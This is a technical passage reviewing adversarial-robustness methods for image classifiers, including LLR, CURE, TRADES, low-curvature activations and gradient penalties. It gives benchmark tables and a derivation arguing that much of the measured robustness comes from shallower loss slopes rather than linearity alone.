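At 4/255, LLR was more accurate than adversarial training on clean and perturbed images, and it trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. The speedup depends on the baseline's 30 attack steps, which are slow to compute and may be more than adversarial training needs. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found almost no difference between training with 4 attack steps and with 16.

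At 16/255, LLR lowered clean accuracy by more than 12 percentage points and didn't improve robustness. Qin and colleagues argue that this budget is too large for a fair test. In one of their examples, the attack removed the curb beside a bobsled and added faint objects to the white background, so the change was perceptible.

On CIFAR-10, they compared methods under increasingly strong attacks, the strongest of which tries every wrong class in turn. These results are for attacks of size 8/255 on Wide-ResNet-40-8 networks with softplus units.

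| Training | Clean | 20-step sign attack | Untargeted attack | Every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training did best under the two weaker attacks, while LLR did best under the strongest. In a separate comparison on a shallower network, switching from a weaker to a stronger attack lowered accuracy by 2.18 points for LLR and 5.64 for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues attribute LLR's smaller drop to its more linear loss, which should allow even a weak attack to get close to the worst perturbation.

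TRADES has no linearity penalty, however, and it lost only 1.12 points between the last two attacks in the table, compared with 2.14 for LLR. A small drop therefore isn't specific to networks trained to be linear. The strongest attack also differs in which classes it targets, so it can succeed even where the logits are linear.

The γ term seems to prevent misleading gradients. With two attack steps and no slope term, LLR training gave 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack, while adversarial training with two steps gave 0.00%. The LLR network's linearization errors on test images were similar to those after 20-step adversarial training. One step was too few for either method, and LLR's accuracy was only 1.60%.

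### The same methods under later tests

CURE scored lower under stronger attacks. Qin and colleagues measured a published CURE network's accuracy at 38.87% under the untargeted attack and 37.57% under the attack that targets every wrong class. Their own versions of CURE reached about 45% under the second attack, helped by softplus units and a different learning-rate schedule.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, tests its entries with AutoAttack. Its introductory paper, *RobustBench*, notes that AutoAttack finds weaknesses that most original evaluations missed. The table lists some of the ranking's 99 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as of April 2026.

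| Rank | Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 67 | TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 69 | LLR | 2019 | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| 79 | Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 87 | CURE | 2019 | 83.11% | 38.50% |

LLR's score is almost exactly what Qin and colleagues reported, which is good evidence that its robustness was real. RobustBench lists the CURE network as a ResNet-18, but the network's clean accuracy matches the WideResNet's, so the original figure to compare is probably 41.4%. If so, CURE lost about three points under AutoAttack, but most of its robustness was also real.

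Much of the progress since 2019 has come from larger networks and more data. The best entry listed without extra or synthetic training data has 58.09% robust accuracy, about five points above LLR. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading network and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate a similar limit for people, because some attacks within the budget produce images that no longer match their labels. The objection Qin and colleagues raised for ImageNet at 16/255 therefore also applies to some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

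On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR's 47.0% is also well below newer results. An adversarially trained Swin-L transformer has 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Activation functions with less curvature

Changing a network's activation functions can also make it less curved, without adding a penalty to the loss. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) measure an activation's curvature by its largest second derivative. They expected lower curvature to increase robustness, based on the quadratic bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

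They tested this with a function that can range from almost linear to almost a ReLU:

f(x) = x · sigmoid(βx).

Its largest second derivative is β/2. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using ten-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives accuracy under PGD at the end of training.

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.76 |
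| β = 1 | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 |
| β = 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.05 |
| β = 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.08 |
| β = 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.57 |
| ReLU | Undefined | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.21 |

Activation functions with low curvature greatly reduced overfitting but didn't make the networks more robust on new images. Test accuracy under attack rose by 5.4 points as the activation's curvature increased twentyfold. Leaky ReLUs, which have a kink but a gentler change of slope than ordinary ReLUs, also reduced overfitting, so the activation doesn't have to be smooth to have this effect.

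When training on CIFAR-100 ran to the end, low curvature raised robust accuracy from 18.81% with ReLU to 24.29% with β = 1. Stopping each run at its best point gave nearly equal accuracies, 25.91% with ReLU and 25.82% with β = 1. The benefit therefore came from a smaller decline in robustness late in training.

Qin and colleagues' results with softplus are also mixed. When they replaced the ReLUs in the Wide-ResNet-40-8 with softplus, accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 46.89% to 49.79% for adversarial training but fell from 50.84% to 50.53% for TRADES.

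A network's curvature depends on its weights as well as its activation function. The function above equals SiLU(βx)/β, where SiLU is the version with β = 1, so a network can undo a change in β by rescaling the weights before and after the activation. Singla and colleagues still found larger Hessian eigenvalues with high-curvature activations, so their networks did not fully undo the change.

### Lower curvature with the slope left alone

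Srinivas and colleagues designed networks that limit the slopes of layers as well as the curvature of activations. Both matter because curvature accumulates through a network. For one function applied after another, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), the second derivative relative to the first is

f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + (f₂″/f₂′) · f₁′,

where f₂ and its derivatives are evaluated at f₁(x). A steep first layer thus magnifies the curvature of the second.

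In the low-curvature networks, each activation is a shifted softplus with a learned sharpness β, and large values of β are penalised. The convolutional and fully connected layers can't increase the distance between two inputs, and another penalty limits how much the normalisation layers can increase it. The bound behind this design doesn't depend on the data, so training needs no Hessians and takes about 1.6 times as long as standard training. CURE took about five times as long, as did three-step adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* found that explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower.

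Unlike CURE and LLR, this method leaves the length of the loss gradient almost unchanged. Srinivas and colleagues could therefore compare networks with low curvature, short gradients or both. The table shows their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-100. C is normalized curvature, and the last two columns give accuracy under PGD at two Euclidean distances.

| Training | Gradient length | C | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 |
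|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

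Reducing C almost fourfold while the gradient stayed long raised accuracy by about two points at either distance. Halving the gradient's length raised accuracy by more than 20 points. Once the gradient was short, lower curvature added another 2.3 points at a distance of 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2. A larger gain at the longer distance is expected, because the effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance.

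The networks trained with CURE and with the gradient penalty both have an average gradient length of 8.9 and are nearly equally robust, but the CURE network has higher normalized curvature. In this comparison, CURE's penalty, which is meant to reduce curvature, seems to have worked mainly by reducing gradient length.

The low-curvature network is an imperfect test because C also falls when every logit shrinks by the same factor, without changing any decision. The limits on the layers' slopes could have shrunk the logits in this way. Comparing the networks' logit gaps would show how much of the fall in C came from straighter logits. The perturbations are also much shorter than those at the usual CIFAR budget of 8/255, so curvature may matter more at that budget.

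### Steep and shallow linear functions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded from CURE that the robustness from adversarial training comes from linearity, whereas under the linear explanation, linearity causes adversarial examples. The two claims seem to contradict each other because "linear" is used for two different properties, a constant slope and a large slope.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, separate these properties in a guarantee. Let G be the correct class's lead over its closest rival, s the steepest rate at which that lead can shrink to first order, and ω(ε) the largest additional loss of lead due to non-linearity. No perturbation of size ε can change the decision if

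G > εs + ω(ε).

For a linear function, ω is zero and only the slope matters. With a lead of 2 and a budget of 1, an attacker can change the decision at a distance of 0.4 if the slope is 5, but can't change it anywhere within the budget if the slope is 0.5, even though both functions are equally linear. If the slope is 0.5 but ω is 3, the guarantee no longer holds, because the lead may shrink faster farther from the input.

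Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is about functions with a large εs, and the curvature penalties are meant to reduce ω, so the two are compatible. The condition also implies that reducing s achieves nothing if G shrinks with it.

If low slope is what makes a linear function robust, penalising the slope should work as long as the network is close enough to linear. Consider FGSM's predicted rise in loss, ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. If the loss is linear within the budget, the worst loss there is exactly

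ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

so adversarial training and a penalty on the gradient's length have the same objective.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin-B transformer on ImageNet with this kind of penalty, using no perturbed images. The table shows its accuracy under AutoAttack alongside that of the same architecture trained with three-step PGD at 4/255.

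| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robustness of adversarial training at 4/255 and took 63% as much computing time per batch. The gap in robustness grew from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. This is expected if the gradient at the clean image is a less accurate guide farther from that image, but the adversarially trained network also had the advantage of being trained at 4/255.

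The activation function made a large difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the same penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLUs and to versions with smooth activations. The GELU version was almost as accurate and robust as with adversarial training, whereas with ReLUs, clean accuracy fell sharply and robustness barely improved.

A ReLU network can have a small gradient on the linear piece that contains an image and a much larger one on the next piece. The penalty depends only on the gradient on the first piece, and its derivative with respect to the weights does not account for how an update will move the borders between pieces. A smooth activation makes the gradient at an image more closely related to the gradients around it. Near-linearity is useful here because it makes a small gradient at one point a reliable sign of small gradients nearby.

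### Why penalising γ also reduces the slope

In Qin and colleagues' experiments, penalising γ without the separate slope term gave 49.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 41.30% on ImageNet, compared with 51.13% and 47.00% for the full LLR penalty on the same networks. These results don't establish that linearity alone provides most of the robustness, because the paper's appendix includes a proof that, under cross-entropy, a small γ also forces the loss to have a small slope if a quadratic approximation is accurate.

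The proof is easiest to follow in terms of averages over the classes. For a perturbation δ, let Δzⱼ be the first-order change in the logit of class j. Let pⱼ be that class's probability at the clean input and M = ΣpⱼΔzⱼ the average change. If y is the correct class, the first-order change in the loss is

δ·∇ℓ(x) = M − Δz_y.

The softmax adds a second-order term, which is half the variance of the logit changes:

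½Σpⱼ(Δzⱼ − M)².

No term in this sum can be negative, and the correct class alone contributes p_y(Δz_y − M)², which equals p_y(δ·∇ℓ(x))². The second-order term is therefore at least ½p_y(δ·∇ℓ(x))². If it accounts for nearly all of the linearization error, it can't exceed γ, so

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2γ/p_y).

The full result adds the error of the quadratic approximation to γ. When the correct class has a probability of 0.9, a γ of 0.1 limits the predicted change in loss to 0.47, and a γ of 0.001 limits it to 0.047. Qin and colleagues present this as an advantage, since minimising γ is enough to keep the loss low throughout the perturbation budget. But it confounds tests of the effect of linearity, because the penalty limits both the departure from linearity and the predicted change in loss.

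The confound is large even when the logits have no curvature. Suppose again that there are two classes and the margin is exactly linear, but now its slope k can vary. The margin is 4 − kt, and the attacker can choose any t between −1 and 1.

| Slope k | Margin at t = 1 | γ | CURE penalty (h = 1, c = 1) | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −4 | 3.86 | 59 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 3.7 | 1 |
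| 2 | 2 | 0.073 | 0.041 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.012 | 0.0009 | 1 |

All four networks have perfectly linear margins. Reducing the slope from 8 to 1 makes the network robust and lowers γ about 300-fold and the CURE penalty almost 70,000-fold. Someone who looked only at the loss would conclude that the network had become far more linear. ELLE would have the same problem because it also measures errors in predicted values of the loss.

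GradAlign would not, since the cosine it uses is 1 for every slope in this example. Of these penalties, it comes closest to targeting non-linearity without reducing the slope. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, adding it to ordinary training didn't significantly improve robustness. Together with the low-curvature networks, this suggests that much of the robustness from CURE and LLR comes from shallower slopes.

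A cleaner intervention would straighten the logits while keeping their slopes and gaps fixed. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) comes part of the way with an objective under which a network's output h should change in proportion to the distance moved along an adversarial perturbation Δ:

h(x + αΔ) − h(x) = α(h(x + Δ) − h(x)), for every α between 0 and 1.

A function that satisfies this condition is exactly linear along Δ but can have any slope. The paper uses the objective as part of adversarial training, which also reduces the slope. Adding the condition to ordinary training, while constraining the slope and the logit gaps to their usual values, would show what linearity contributes by itself.
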